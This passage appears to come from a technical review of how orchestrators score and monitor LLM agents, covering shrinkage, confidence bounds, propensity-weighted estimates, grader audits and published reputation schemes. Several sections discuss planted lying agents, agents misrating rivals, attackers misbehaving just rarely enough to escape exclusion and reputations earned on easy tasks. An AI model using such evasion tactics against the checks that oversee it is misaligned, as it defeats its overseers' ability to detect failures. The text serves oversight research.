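A minimum share also leaves the orchestrator comparing agents on different subtasks. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) similarly argues that balancing makes neglected experts run more often but does not show the gate which alternative would have worked better on a particular token. An orchestrator can find out which of two agents does better on a subtask by running both on it.

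If that would take too many resources, the orchestrator should choose at random which subtasks go to neglected agents. Adding a bias to a neglected agent's score tends to send it the subtasks on which its score was already closest to the leader's, so its results may look better than they would on ordinary work.

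## Scoring methods that correct the record

The right way to correct an orchestrator's record depends on what made the record wrong. The orchestrator can correct some errors just by calculating scores differently. Others require new evidence, such as a second agent's attempt at the same subtask or a human review of a sample of the work.

### Shrinkage for short records

Luck distorts short records the most. Shrinkage reduces its effect by treating each agent as if it had already done some trials with average results:

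score = (prior trials × pool average + successes) / (prior trials + attempts)

Suppose the pool average is 70% and the prior counts as ten trials. An agent with 5 successes in 5 attempts scores (7 + 5) / 15 = 0.80, and an agent with 82 successes in 100 attempts scores (7 + 82) / 110 = 0.81. Their plain averages are 100% and 82%, so shrinkage reverses the ranking.

Shrinkage also reduces the optimizer's curse. When ten agents with true success rates of 70% each attempted five subtasks, the top plain average was about 97%. This prior would lower it to about 79%, which is still too high because the prior allows for differences that these ten agents don't have. The right strength depends on how much agents really differ:

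prior trials = average × (1 − average) / variance of true rates − 1

If agents' true success rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the prior should count as (0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² − 1 = 20 trials. The orchestrator can estimate the variance of the true rates from the pool's results by subtracting the variation expected from chance, an approach called empirical Bayes.

Shrinkage works badly for unusual agents, and it protects against overrating lucky newcomers partly by underrating excellent ones. *Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for its expected squared error. With five results and the ten-trial prior, shrinkage cuts the typical error from 18 points to 9 for an agent with a true rate of 80%, but raises it from 10 points to 17 for an agent with a true rate of 95%.

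Wu and colleagues also compared a Bayesian record with raw success rates on 40 finance tasks. Their system scored written procedures instead of agents, and used the scores to decide when to revise or retire a procedure. On their own software, the Bayesian version completed 28 tasks with each of two DeepSeek models, while the raw-rate version completed 15 and 18. On an existing agent framework, the Bayesian version completed 21 and 26 tasks, and the raw-rate version completed 21 and 23. Many of the raw-rate runs on their own software stopped before producing a valid answer, so it is unclear how much of the gap there came from better estimates.

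The agents in a pool also have to be comparable. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025), a paper on online product experiments, warns that empirical Bayes assumes all the pooled items come from the same distribution, an assumption that is often false. If a pool holds nine cheap agents and one built on a far stronger model, shrinkage pulls the strong agent towards an average that is a poor guide to its performance. A developer could instead shrink each agent towards the average for similar models.

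### Separate scores that share evidence

The same formula can give an agent a separate score for each kind of subtask. Suppose an agent scores 0.81 across its other work but has completed only one of four database subtasks. A plain average of those four would be 0.25, and a single overall score would not show the failures. With a prior worth ten trials at the agent's own 0.81, its database score is (8.1 + 1) / 14 = 0.65. If its database record reached 10 of 40, the score would fall to 0.36.

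*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this approach to test language models and calls it partial pooling. Partial pooling treats tasks as related but not identical.

Partial pooling fails when success at one kind of work does not predict success at another. A search agent that cannot edit files might score 0.81 on searches. After ten failed edits, its editing score would still be 8.1 / 20 = 0.41. A developer should handle this with a permissions rule rather than statistics.

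A router can also combine evidence from similar questions. In *Breaking the Tie* (2026), Lu, Ji and colleagues grouped questions by meaning and counted each model's correct answers in each group. When several models answered a question correctly, the router was trained to favor those that did well across the group. A model that guessed correctly only once would therefore get little credit.

With five models, this router averaged 79.8% across seven tests, while the best single-model strategy averaged 78.8%. The researchers report that giving partial credit to every correct model, instead of all the credit to the group's best one, raised the average from 71.3% to 79.8%. A gain that large is surprising because their formula weights each model by e raised to its number of correct answers. A model with 60 correct answers would get about 148 times the weight of one with 55, so in a large group,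 partial credit should have almost the same effect as giving the best model all the credit. The method also requires every model's result on every training question, and developers must recalculate the group scores when they add a model.

### Adjusting for difficulty

To correct a record that favours an agent with easy work, the orchestrator can compare agents on a standard mix of subtasks:

adjusted score = sum over kinds of (share of that kind in the mix × success rate on that kind)

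In the earlier example of easy and hard subtasks, weighting the two types equally gives A a score of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% and B a score of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%. B moves ahead, but A's score also becomes less certain, because half of it now depends on only ten hard subtasks. Its standard error doubles from about 3.7 to 7.4 points. B's lead of 12.5 points is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so a cautious orchestrator would collect more results from A on hard subtasks.

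Sorting subtasks into two kinds is crude. Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational tests, places agents and tasks on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If easy subtasks have difficulty 0 and hard ones 3, and A has ability 2.2 and B has 3.0, the model predicts that A will succeed on 90% of easy subtasks and 31% of hard ones, and B on 95% and 50%. These rates match their records almost exactly. The model can also predict results for subtasks of intermediate difficulty. At difficulty 1.5, A should succeed 67% of the time and B 82%. More complex versions multiply the gap between ability and difficulty by the task's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

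An orchestrator has no results from which to estimate a new subtask's difficulty. *VDAR-Router* (2026) uses a Rasch model to measure each question's difficulty, but only after the candidate models have answered it. *IRT-Router* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) predicts a question's difficulty and discrimination from its text. It also predicts each model's ability, along 25 dimensions, from a profile that includes the model's developer, release date and main features.

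They tested this on 20 models. With most of the weight on quality, the simpler of their two routers scored 80.7% and cost $0.42, compared with 77.5% and $12.93 for always using GPT-4o. However, one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-Chat, averaged 81% on the training questions by itself, so most of the gain over GPT-4o may have come from finding a good cheap model rather than from matching questions to models.

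The router was also weak at judging a model it had not seen before. Its predictions of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku would answer a question correctly were right 67% of the time. A profile can mislead a router just as an agent's description can mislead an orchestrator, so it would be safer to estimate ability from results once they are available.

Item-response models have data from fewer test-takers in AI than in schools. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an exam may have thousands of students, while a benchmark may have many questions but few distinct models. Asking the same model again reduces noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker. The problem is even harder for an orchestrator if each subtask is unique and goes to one agent. A failure could then mean that the agent is weak or that the subtask is hard, and an item-response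 model can separate the two only if some subtasks go to more than one agent or the orchestrator can group similar ones.

### Ranking by a lower or an upper bound

Shrinkage gives a single best estimate and hides how uncertain it is. An orchestrator can instead calculate a range of plausible success rates and rank agents by one end of it. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends the lower end of a range called the Wilson interval:

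lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the plain average, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Changing the first minus sign to a plus gives the upper bound. In Miller's example, an item with 2 positive ratings out of 2 should not outrank one with 100 out of 101. Their lower bounds, 0.34 and 0.95, put them in the right order.

The next table applies four scores to four agents, with the same ten-trial prior for shrinkage.

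| Record | Plain average | With shrinkage | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 of 100 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| No attempts | None | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The lower bound ranks the agent with the long record first, while the upper bound ranks it last, behind even the agent that has failed half of its attempts. Miller later proposed a Bayesian score as a more flexible solution in *Bayesian Average Ratings* (2012).

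Ranking by the lower bound limits bad assignments but favors agents that already have long records. To overtake an agent with 82 successes in 100 tasks, a newcomer would need 11 successes in a row, which it can't get if the orchestrator never chooses it. The established agent's lower bound also rises as it completes more tasks, even if its success rate stays the same. At 820 successes in 1,000, the bound is 0.79, and a newcomer would need 15 successes in a row. Ranking by the upper bound, as UCB does, gives neglected agents another chance but assigns real work to agents that may be poor.

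*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that using a lower bound on each option's value guards against overestimation when a learner has only old data and cannot explore, while an upper bound suits a learner that can keep learning. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses a lower-bound rule for fixed data, which subtracts a penalty from each option's estimated value. The penalty is smaller for options with more trials.

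Most orchestrators fall between these cases because they start with a log and then continue to work. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) show how each rule can fail there in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. With one choice left, a learner that follows the upper bound may pick an untested option even though it can't use what it discovers. Over a long run, a learner that follows the lower bound may never try the best option.

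Their method switches between the two rules using an exploration budget. The benchmark is the best lower bound in the log minus a small margin. Each safe choice adds that margin to the budget, and exploring an option reduces the budget by the benchmark minus that option's own lower bound. The budget also includes the margins that future safe choices would add.

Suppose the best lower bound is 0.73 and the margin is 0.05, so the benchmark is 0.68. Trying an agent with a lower bound of zero counts as a shortfall of 0.68, which takes 14 safe choices to make up at 0.05 each. An orchestrator with ten subtasks would never try that agent, while one with 50 could try it at once. Sentenac and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as the better of the two rules for a run of any length. The margin still has to suit the user's tolerance for mistakes.

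The stakes of the subtask matter as much as the length of the run. Moslem and Kelleher point out that sending a hard query to a weak model risks a wrong answer, while sending an easy one to a strong model only wastes time and money. An orchestrator could use the lower bound for changes to a live billing system and the upper bound for drafts that automated tests will check. An agent's success on the drafts would then be useful but imperfect evidence about its billing work.

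Neither bound protects against biased grades, because more results only narrow the interval around the wrong success rate.

### Estimating results the orchestrator did not see

If an orchestrator assigns work by probability, a developer can apply EXP3's correction for propensity to its old log. For each agent, the inverse-propensity estimate is the average over all subtasks of:

result / propensity, if the agent got the subtask, or 0 if it did not

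Suppose agent B's record of 19 successes in 20 easy subtasks and 40 in 80 hard ones came from a log of 100 easy and 100 hard subtasks. The orchestrator had given B a 20% chance of each easy subtask and an 80% chance of each hard one. The estimate is:

(19 / 0.2 + 40 / 0.8) / 200 = (95 + 50) / 200 = 72.5%

This equals B's difficulty-adjusted score. The developer needed to know only how likely B had been to receive each subtask, not which subtasks were hard.

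The estimate can vary widely, because each success on an easy subtask counts as 5 and everything else counts as 0. A doubly robust estimate reduces this noise by starting from a prediction of the agent's result:

estimate = prediction + (result − prediction) / propensity, if the agent got the subtask
estimate = prediction, if it did not

Suppose the prediction for B on easy subtasks is 0.9. If B doesn't get the subtask, the estimate stays at 0.9. If B gets it and succeeds, the estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 / 0.2 = 1.4. If B gets it and fails, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.9 / 0.2 = −3.6. The last two are impossible as success rates, but the estimates average exactly 0.95, B's success rate on easy subtasks. They also vary much less, so the orchestrator would need only about one-sixteenth as many easy subtasks for the same precision.

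The method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. If the log wrongly recorded B's propensity as 0.4, the average would still be 0.95 with a prediction of 0.95, but only 0.78 with a prediction of 0.6.

Neither method can recover results for an agent that had no chance of being chosen. An orchestrator that always picks the agent with the top score gives every other agent a propensity of zero, so its log has no results from those agents to reweight. Very small propensities are nearly as bad, since one success at a propensity of 1% counts as 100. Developers often limit these weights, which reduces noise but introduces some bias.

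A language model that names an agent in its reply doesn't normally record how likely it was to name another. The developer could have the model produce a probability for each agent, then have ordinary code draw an agent using those probabilities and log both. Propensities estimated afterwards are less reliable, because the log may omit something that influenced the choice. If the orchestrator sent urgent bugs to A and did not record their urgency, errors caused by haste could unfairly lower A's score.

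### Causal LLM Routing

In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a router on logs that record only the deployed model's result for each question. They estimate the propensities, which are the probabilities that each model was chosen for a given question, and predict every model's utility, which is its accuracy minus a penalty for cost. They combine the two into doubly robust estimates that fill in the missing results. They then train the router to minimise regret, which is the difference in utility between the best model for each question and the one the router picks.

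They simulated such logs from about 44,000 questions that 13 models had all answered. The table shows average utility at three cost penalties.

| Method | No penalty | Medium penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on every model's results | 86.0 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| Regret training on the log | 85.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 |
| Doubly robust estimates, without regret training | 83.5 | 63.6 | 54.6 |
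| Separate prediction for each model | 83.3 | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| Standard method that ignores selection | 66.9 | 54.1 | 39.0 |

The full method came within two points of a router trained on complete data. But the doubly robust estimates seem to have contributed little, since using them without regret training improved on the simpler predictions by about half a point or less.

The simulated logs were also easier to correct than a real orchestrator's would be. A model that would answer correctly was at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that would not, so every model had at least a 3% chance of being chosen for each question. An orchestrator that strongly favoured one model would leave much less evidence about the others.

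The simulation was also a harder test because it broke one of the method's assumptions. The method assumes that the question's text explains any link between the choice of model and its result, but in the simulation the choice depended directly on whether each model would answer correctly. A model with a true success rate of 60% would therefore show a rate of about 80% in the log, and propensities estimated from the text could correct this only in part. Routing still worked well, probably because the bias inflated every model's record and largely preserved their order. The test is therefore better evidence that the method can choose between models than that it can recover their true success rates.

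Wei and colleagues let BaRP try different models on the same question, but *Causal LLM Routing* trains a router on choices that someone else has already made, which is usually what a developer with an old log has to do.

### When old results stop being relevant

A record can be accurate and then become wrong because the agent changes. Discounting old results, as an exponential moving average does, helps the score catch up:

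weight = d^(number of newer results)

Suppose an agent has completed 400 of 500 subtasks when an update lowers its true success rate from 80% to 50%. After 50 more subtasks, its plain average is still about 77%. With d at 0.98, its discounted average is about 61%. Even at a steady 80% success rate, though, the discounted average would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

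The orchestrator can also discount old results over time, so that evidence about an agent fades even when the agent gets no work. Suppose an unlucky agent has completed 1 of 10 subtasks, which gives it a score of 0.40 with the ten-trial prior. If its results lose 2% of their weight each time the orchestrator assigns any subtask, its score rises to 0.63 after 100 assignments to other agents. To overtake a leader at 0.81, the agent still needs the orchestrator to explore by trying it on new subtasks.

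When a developer knows that an agent's model, instructions or tools have changed, resetting the agent's record corrects its score faster than discounting old results. The orchestrator logs the agent's version with every result and starts a new record for each version. It can use the old score as a weak prior for the new record. If the agent that succeeded in 82 of 100 trials is modified and then completes only 3 of 10 subtasks, a prior worth ten trials at its old score of 0.81 gives a new score of 0.56. Adding the new results to the old record would give 0.77.

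Resetting an agent's record after trivial updates discards useful evidence, and a provider may change a model without announcing it, so a developer can look for sudden drops in the agent's success rate. If an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, it has only about a 0.3% chance of completing 10 or fewer of 20 similar subtasks. Checking many agents after every result will still produce some false alarms.

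Trained routers have a similar problem, which Moslem and Kelleher call router staleness. A router is trained on a fixed pool of models and becomes outdated when a provider adds, removes or updates one. Some newer routers avoid full retraining. One profiles a new model by testing it on a representative set of questions, and another repeats its selection procedure whenever the pool changes. Moslem and Kelleher also describe a bandit method that detects changes in a model's performance during fine-tuning.

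Bao and colleagues keep OrcaRouter's model pool fixed during each interval and reconfigure it between intervals. This makes results within an interval easier to compare, but a model that gets worse partway through stays in the pool until the interval ends.

### Testing agents on the same work

An orchestrator can also test agents directly, which avoids many of the assumptions behind these corrections. It can mix finished subtasks with known answers into an agent's normal work, without marking them as tests. If every agent gets the same tests with the same correct inputs, no agent benefits from easier work or another agent's repairs.

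Hidden tests can also overrate an agent, because subtasks with known answers may be easier than new ones and an agent that keeps notes may remember the answers. The scores are also rough. With 40 tests, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The orchestrator can also rerun a random sample of real subtasks with other agents. Suppose agents A and B both fix the same 55% of bugs, only A fixes another 5%, only B fixes another 25%, and neither fixes the rest. Their success rates are then 60% and 80%. Telling them apart reliably takes about 80 bugs each if they work on different bugs, but only about 50 if they work on the same ones, because this removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. A has already attempted those 50 bugs in the original work, so the orchestrator only has to run B on them.

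Such reruns are practical with software because a developer can give B exactly what A received and then discard the result. An employer comparing two freelancers this way would have to pay for the job twice, and a worker cannot forget a first attempt. Reruns are harder for agents that act on the outside world, such as by sending emails or making purchases, because the orchestrator would need a realistic simulation.

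### Auditing the grader

A rerun still needs a grade. If a developer knows how often the grader makes mistakes, the earlier formula for recorded success rates can be turned around:

true success rate = (recorded rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

As before, f is the share of bad work that the grader passes, and m is the share of good work that it fails. With f at 20% and m at 5%, a recorded rate of 65% becomes (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that developers need a set of human-graded examples to make this correction. With many judge grades, the corrected result can be more precise than human grading alone.

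However, the correction fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different agents' work. In the earlier example, persuasive failures raised an agent's recorded rate to 81%, although its true rate was 60%. Correcting with the usual f of 20% would leave its score at 81%.

In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) tested this problem on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. Applying the same correction to all four produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never recovered the full ranking in 250 runs. They also cite an analysis of real web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Such judges would underrate agents that take many steps.

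The proposed remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the work and combine those grades with the judge's in a doubly robust estimate. The developer sets the propensity, which is the chance that a person checks a given piece of work, in advance. In the simulations, this method kept the average error for each agent below 0.3 points. Concentrating human checks on uncertain cases helped only slightly. In one test, giving every piece of work the same chance of being checked produced estimates with about 8% more variance than the ideal plan.

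*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with audit rates of 5% to 15%. Its guarantee depends on random human checks, not on the judges' accuracy, so it held in simulations even when all the judges failed on the same 8% of cases. Better judges only reduce the number of checks needed. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) adds that judge scores alone cannot guarantee finding the best option, no matter how many scores are collected. Checking only suspicious cases also biases the sample unless the developer corrects for how those cases were selected.

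### What a check costs

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses the variance of a doubly robust estimate to calculate how many human reviews a developer needs. The same idea gives a price for information:

cost per unit of information = cost per subtask × variance per subtask

Suppose a human review costs $5 and a judge's grade costs one cent. An agent's true success rate is 80%, so each human grade has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the judge's grades explain half of it. If people check a random 10% of subtasks, the average cost per subtask is $0.51 and the variance is 0.08 + 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.88. The cost per unit of information is the product of the two, about $0.45, compared with $5 × 0.16 = $0.80 for human grading alone.

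The mixed plan would need about 980 subtasks and 98 human reviews, at a total cost of about $500, to estimate the agent's success rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Human grading alone would need about 178 reviews and cost $890. If the judge's grades were uncorrelated with the human grades, the mixed plan would also need about 178 reviews, and the small amount spent on the judge would be wasted.

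Repeated checking can also mislead a developer who stops as soon as one agent appears to be ahead. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every subtask contained the true rate throughout only 53.5% of runs. An interval designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5% of runs but was wider. Its guarantee covers an agent that stays the same and independently drawn tasks, so it would not hold if the agent learned or changed versions during the audit.

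The final grader also limits how accurate any audit can be. If human reviewers pass all good work and a fifth of bad work, an agent with a true success rate of 60% will score about 68%, no matter how many subtasks they review. Adding reviewers who miss the same errors won't lower that score, but a better test might. For example, the developer could run the repaired tax code on orders whose correct tax they already know.

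## Reputation schemes tested on language-model agents

Several research groups have built reputation scores into systems of language-model agents and measured whether the scores help. When all the agents are honest, the scores typically add only one or two percentage points of accuracy. They help much more when the researchers plant agents that give wrong answers on purpose.

### How five systems keep score

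In ORCH, all three models work on every question, so Zhou and Chan use the models' moving averages only to choose which model splits the question into parts and which merges the three analyses. ORCH answered 81.3% of 300 MMLU questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best single model.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ORCH scored 94.0% and the best single model scored 44.0%. That gap is probably misleading, because Zhou and Chan measured 27.7% for GPT-4o mini alone, while *Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.5% for the same model on GSM8K.

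Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, have agents rate one another's work, and ratings from agents with better reputations count for more. If an agent's weighted rating w, here on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold, the first formula applies. If not, the second does:

new reputation = old + 0.1 × w × (1 − old)
new reputation = old − 0.1 × w × old

The second formula appears to contain a mistake. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 for a rating of 0.5 but only 0.005 for a rating of 0.1, although according to the text, worse work should lower reputation more. With three agents chosen from a pool of 18, DRF solved 92.9% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 88.3% for the best competing system.

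Yang and colleagues' system, BiRouter, has no central orchestrator. Each agent passes the job to another, which it chooses using this score:

score = reputation × (0.3 × relevance to the whole task + 0.7 × fit with the next step)

In BiRouter, a language model grades the agents after each task and chooses a multiplier for each one's reputation. The paper does not give the multipliers or name the grading model. If a success multiplied reputation by 1.1 and a failure by 0.8, an agent that started at 1 and had a true success rate of 60% would typically have a reputation of 0.04 after 100 tasks. One with a true rate of 80% would have about 24, unless the system set an upper limit. Such scores can rank agents, but they greatly exaggerate the differences between them. BiRouter averaged 91.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 87.2% for the best competitor that had results on all six.

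Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, borrow from networks of mobile devices that pass messages without a central controller. In their system, RAPS, each agent keeps two counts for every other agent it deals with, one of bad results and one of good results. Both start at 1, and each new result changes them:

new count = 0.9 × old count + 1, if the result was of that kind
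new count = 0.9 × old count, if it was not
score = bad count / (bad count + good count)

A high score is therefore bad, and an agent stops messaging any agent whose score reaches 0.7. It can also ask other agents for their counts and add a fraction of these to its own, but it should accept a report only if it trusts the witness or the report roughly agrees with its own record. The printed trust rule seems to be reversed, since it gives a higher trust rating to a witness whose reports often disagree. RAPS averaged 90.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 88.0% for the best competitor.

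Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, use a central orchestrator and a moving average with two penalties:

new reputation = η × old + (1 − η) × (latest performance − κ × lifetime failure rate − μ × recent anomaly rate)

DART keeps the result between 0 and 1. Latest performance combines success, quality, skill match and the result of an automatic check, minus a penalty for lateness. The anomaly rate measures how badly the agent's last few tasks went. DART considers each agent's skill match, reputation and workload when assigning a task.

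The lifetime failure rate makes each failure lower the score long after it happens. If performance is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, κ is 0.5 and μ is 0, agents with true success rates of 60% and 80% would average scores of 0.40 and 0.70. The penalty widens the gap between them but also puts both scores below the true success rates. In five simulated runs of 150 tasks, the full system completed 93.3% of tasks, compared with 89.1% for a version that chose agents by skill match alone.

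### What reputation adds

These headline results also depend on how each system divides the work and combines answers. To isolate the effect of reputation, the next table compares each system with a version without reputation.

| System | How a score changes | Who grades | Honest agents, without → with reputation | Planted bad agents, without → with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCH | Moving average | Answer key | 81.3% → 82.0% (MMLU) | Not tested |
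| DRF | Steps up or down | Other agents | Not reported | Not reported |
| BiRouter | Multiplied by a chosen number | A language model | 92.3% → 94.1% (GSM8K) | 84.8% → 92.4% |
| RAPS | Discounted counts plus testimony | Other agents | 86.9% → 88.2% (MMLU) | 33.3% → 83.0% (three liars among five agents) |
| DART | Moving average with penalties | Automatic checks and GPT-4o | 89.1% → 90.4% (simulated tasks) | Tested only with reputation |

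Most of the gains with honest agents are small enough to be due to chance. On MMLU, ORCH's moving average led to 15 extra correct answers and 13 extra wrong ones. RAPS gained two questions out of 153. DART gained two tasks per run of 150, but results varied by about that much between runs. Still, all four comparisons favour reputation, so a small benefit is likely.

A large benefit from reputation would have been surprising, because there were few differences between agents for it to detect. BiRouter's agents all ran on GPT-4o mini and differed mainly in their instructions, and RAPS also used a single model for all its agents. Reputation should matter more when agents use different models and tools, but none of these comparisons tests that well. ORCH uses three different models but never has to choose among them for the main work.

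BiRouter provides the clearest evidence from tests with planted bad agents that reputation scores help. Yang and colleagues added as many unreliable agents as there were normal ones, then compared BiRouter with a version that fixed every reputation at 1. Using reputation improved accuracy by about 7.6 percentage points on both GSM8K and HumanEval.

RAPS shows a larger effect, but the cause is less certain. Each agent has a checker that grades the work it receives, and the version without reputation also seems to lack this checker. In an example from Li and colleagues, the checker rejects a lying agent's calculation and the system continues with another agent's correct one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from catching wrong answers rather than from tracking which agents gave them.

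The published algorithm makes this more likely. It starts each question with an empty record and allows at most five rounds. One bad result raises an agent's score only to 0.68, just below the cutoff, so an agent relying on its own evidence would exclude a liar only after a second bad result. The paper doesn't test testimony separately, and it leaves carrying reputations between sessions to future work.

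### Whether a low-rated agent gets another chance

ORCH avoids lock-out in its default setting by using every model on every question. DRF adds a UCB bonus that is larger for agents it has chosen less often. After 90 selections, an agent chosen five times gets a bonus of 1.34 and one chosen ten times gets 0.95. The 0.39 difference is enough to offset a considerably worse reputation.

However, DRF automatically adds agents with reputations of at least 0.9 to the team. An agent that starts at 0.5 and always receives ratings of 0.9 would reach that threshold in 18 rounds. Three such agents could fill a three-agent team and end exploration. Lou and colleagues also exempt these agents from further reputation checks, although their written algorithm still updates the reputation of every agent it uses. If the exemption applies, an agent that becomes overrated after reaching 0.9 could stay on the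 team indefinitely.

BiRouter and DART convert their scores into probabilities, so low-rated agents would still get plenty of work. If two agents each have a combined relevance and fit of 0.7 for a task, but BiRouter gives one a reputation of 1 and the other 0, the second would still get the task a third of the time. In DART, if the three factors have equal weight, two equally busy agents with the same skill match of 0.9 but reputations of 0.8 and 0.2 would be chosen about 54% and 46% of the time.

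Both papers are inconsistent about this, because each also describes choosing the agent with the highest score. DART's results look more like random selection with nearly equal odds. Its three planted agents received 12.4% of tasks in the first 50 rounds, and an equal split among all 22 agents would have given them 13.6%. If reputation has so little effect on which agents get tasks, that could explain why it improved DART's results so little.

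RAPS has the opposite problem. Two bad results at the start raise an agent's score to 0.77, high enough that the agent that graded them sends it no more work. An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time would be cut off this way in 4% of cases. Discounting the old results doesn't help, because it shrinks both counts equally and leaves the score unchanged.

RAPS also does not favour the better of two acceptable agents. Over a long record, agents with true success rates of 60% and 80% would have bad scores of about 0.4 and 0.2. Both are well below 0.7, so RAPS would choose between them by how well their descriptions match the message.

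### Exploration by accident

With a moving average, an orchestrator that always picks the highest score can still return to a neglected agent. In the earlier two-agent example, with λ at 0.9 and a starting score of 0.5, B's score stays at 0.45 after its one failure while A's keeps changing, so the orchestrator picks B again if A's score falls below 0.45.

Over time, A's score varies around its true success rate of 0.60, with a standard deviation of:

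√(p × (1 − p) × (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)) = √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 / 1.9) ≈ 0.11

B's score is only about 1.3 standard deviations below A's average. If A's score is 0.60, three failures in a row lower it to 0.437, and the orchestrator tries B again. A takes about 24 subtasks on average to fail three times in a row.

B has an 80% chance of succeeding on its new trial, which would raise its score to 0.505 and keep it in the lead. Once B's score reaches about 0.80, it would take six failures in a row to bring it below 0.45, and the chance of that on any given six subtasks is about 1 in 16,000. So the orchestrator usually ends up with the better agent, even though nobody designed it to explore.

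A longer memory largely removes this effect because each failure moves the score less. With λ at 0.99, B's first failure lowers its score to 0.495, and A's score might still fall below that in the first few subtasks. But once A's score has risen to around 0.60, its standard deviation is about 0.035, so B's score is three standard deviations lower. The orchestrator could then go thousands of subtasks without trying B again. A running average reduces the effect further because its fluctuations keep shrinking as results accumulate.

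Generous grading has a similar effect. If the grader passes half of A's bad work, A's score averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.09. B's frozen score of 0.45 is nearly four standard deviations below that average. Accidental exploration is therefore least likely to help when the grader inflates the leader's score.

It also requires the orchestrator to compare agents with one another. In RAPS, an excluded agent has to get below a fixed cutoff to be readmitted, so a bad run by the current favourite does not bring it back.

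### Difficulty, graders and planted liars

None of the five systems adjusts reputation for the difficulty of an agent's work. ORCH largely avoids the problem because its models face the same questions. DART's test used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks but did not ensure that each agent received the same mix. DART pays agents more for more complex tasks, but its reputation formula does not include complexity.

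The graders are often not independent either. DRF uses DeepSeek-R1 for both the work and the ratings, and RAPS uses one unnamed commercial model for both. As with Symphony-Coord's majority vote, agents could approve mistakes they would make themselves. ORCH avoids this by grading against an answer key. DART checks answers or runs tests where it can, which is more practical for live jobs.

Agents that rate one another may also lie about their rivals, and neither DRF nor RAPS clearly tests this. DRF's prompt tells some agents to do bad work, but its prompt for rating work doesn't tell them to lie, so these agents may still have rated others honestly. The RAPS paper does not report whether its planted liars also lied when rating other agents.

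The planted agents were usually much worse than an ordinary overrated agent. RAPS told them to tell only lies, and BiRouter rewrote their instructions so that they would produce wrong answers. DRF told its low-ability agents to be mostly incorrect, but it also included medium- and high-ability agents. Over 30 programming problems, reputation separated the high group from the low group, while the medium group's reputations fluctuated. This comes closer to testing differences in skill, but telling a model to perform badly may not produce the mistakes that a weaker model would make.

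DART's three planted agents worked honestly for 29 rounds, then corrupted 100%, 70% or 60% of their outputs. DART permanently excluded them after 2, 11 and 20 rounds and excluded no honest agents. This resembles the problem of an agent that gets worse after earning a good reputation, except that the worst agent had not earned one. Its reputation was 0.50 when its attack began, the same as every agent's starting score.

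The exclusions also depended on the anomaly rate over each agent's last five tasks, not directly on its reputation. Kumal and colleagues did not repeat the attack without reputation, so it is unclear whether reputation contributed anything. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the rules could misbehave rarely enough to avoid exclusion.

### Proposals for delegation between agents

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose, but do not test, measures that could address several of these weaknesses. They warn that an agent could inflate a general reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They therefore suggest replacing a single score with context-specific credentials, signed statements from other agents or organisations about a particular skill, such as translating legal documents.

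A credential for a specific skill, such as legal translation, would be more informative than a public registry entry that lists only an overall completion rate. But an agent could still earn the credential on easy contracts, and the credential is only as reliable as the issuer's tests. The SkillOrchestra experiment also gives only modest evidence that separate skill scores help.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest splitting jobs until someone can verify each part, which would make it easier to credit the right agent. They propose graduated authority, under which agents that have earned little trust would face limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with good reputations would work with minimal intervention.

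Checking agents with good reputations less often would save effort on reliable agents but make overrated ones harder to detect. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its subtasks and every check catches a failure. If the orchestrator checks 20% of the agent's work, it will find the first failure after about 13 subtasks on average. If the agent's reputation reduces checks to 2%, this takes 125 subtasks. Randomly auditing every agent at a minimum rate would limit the delay.

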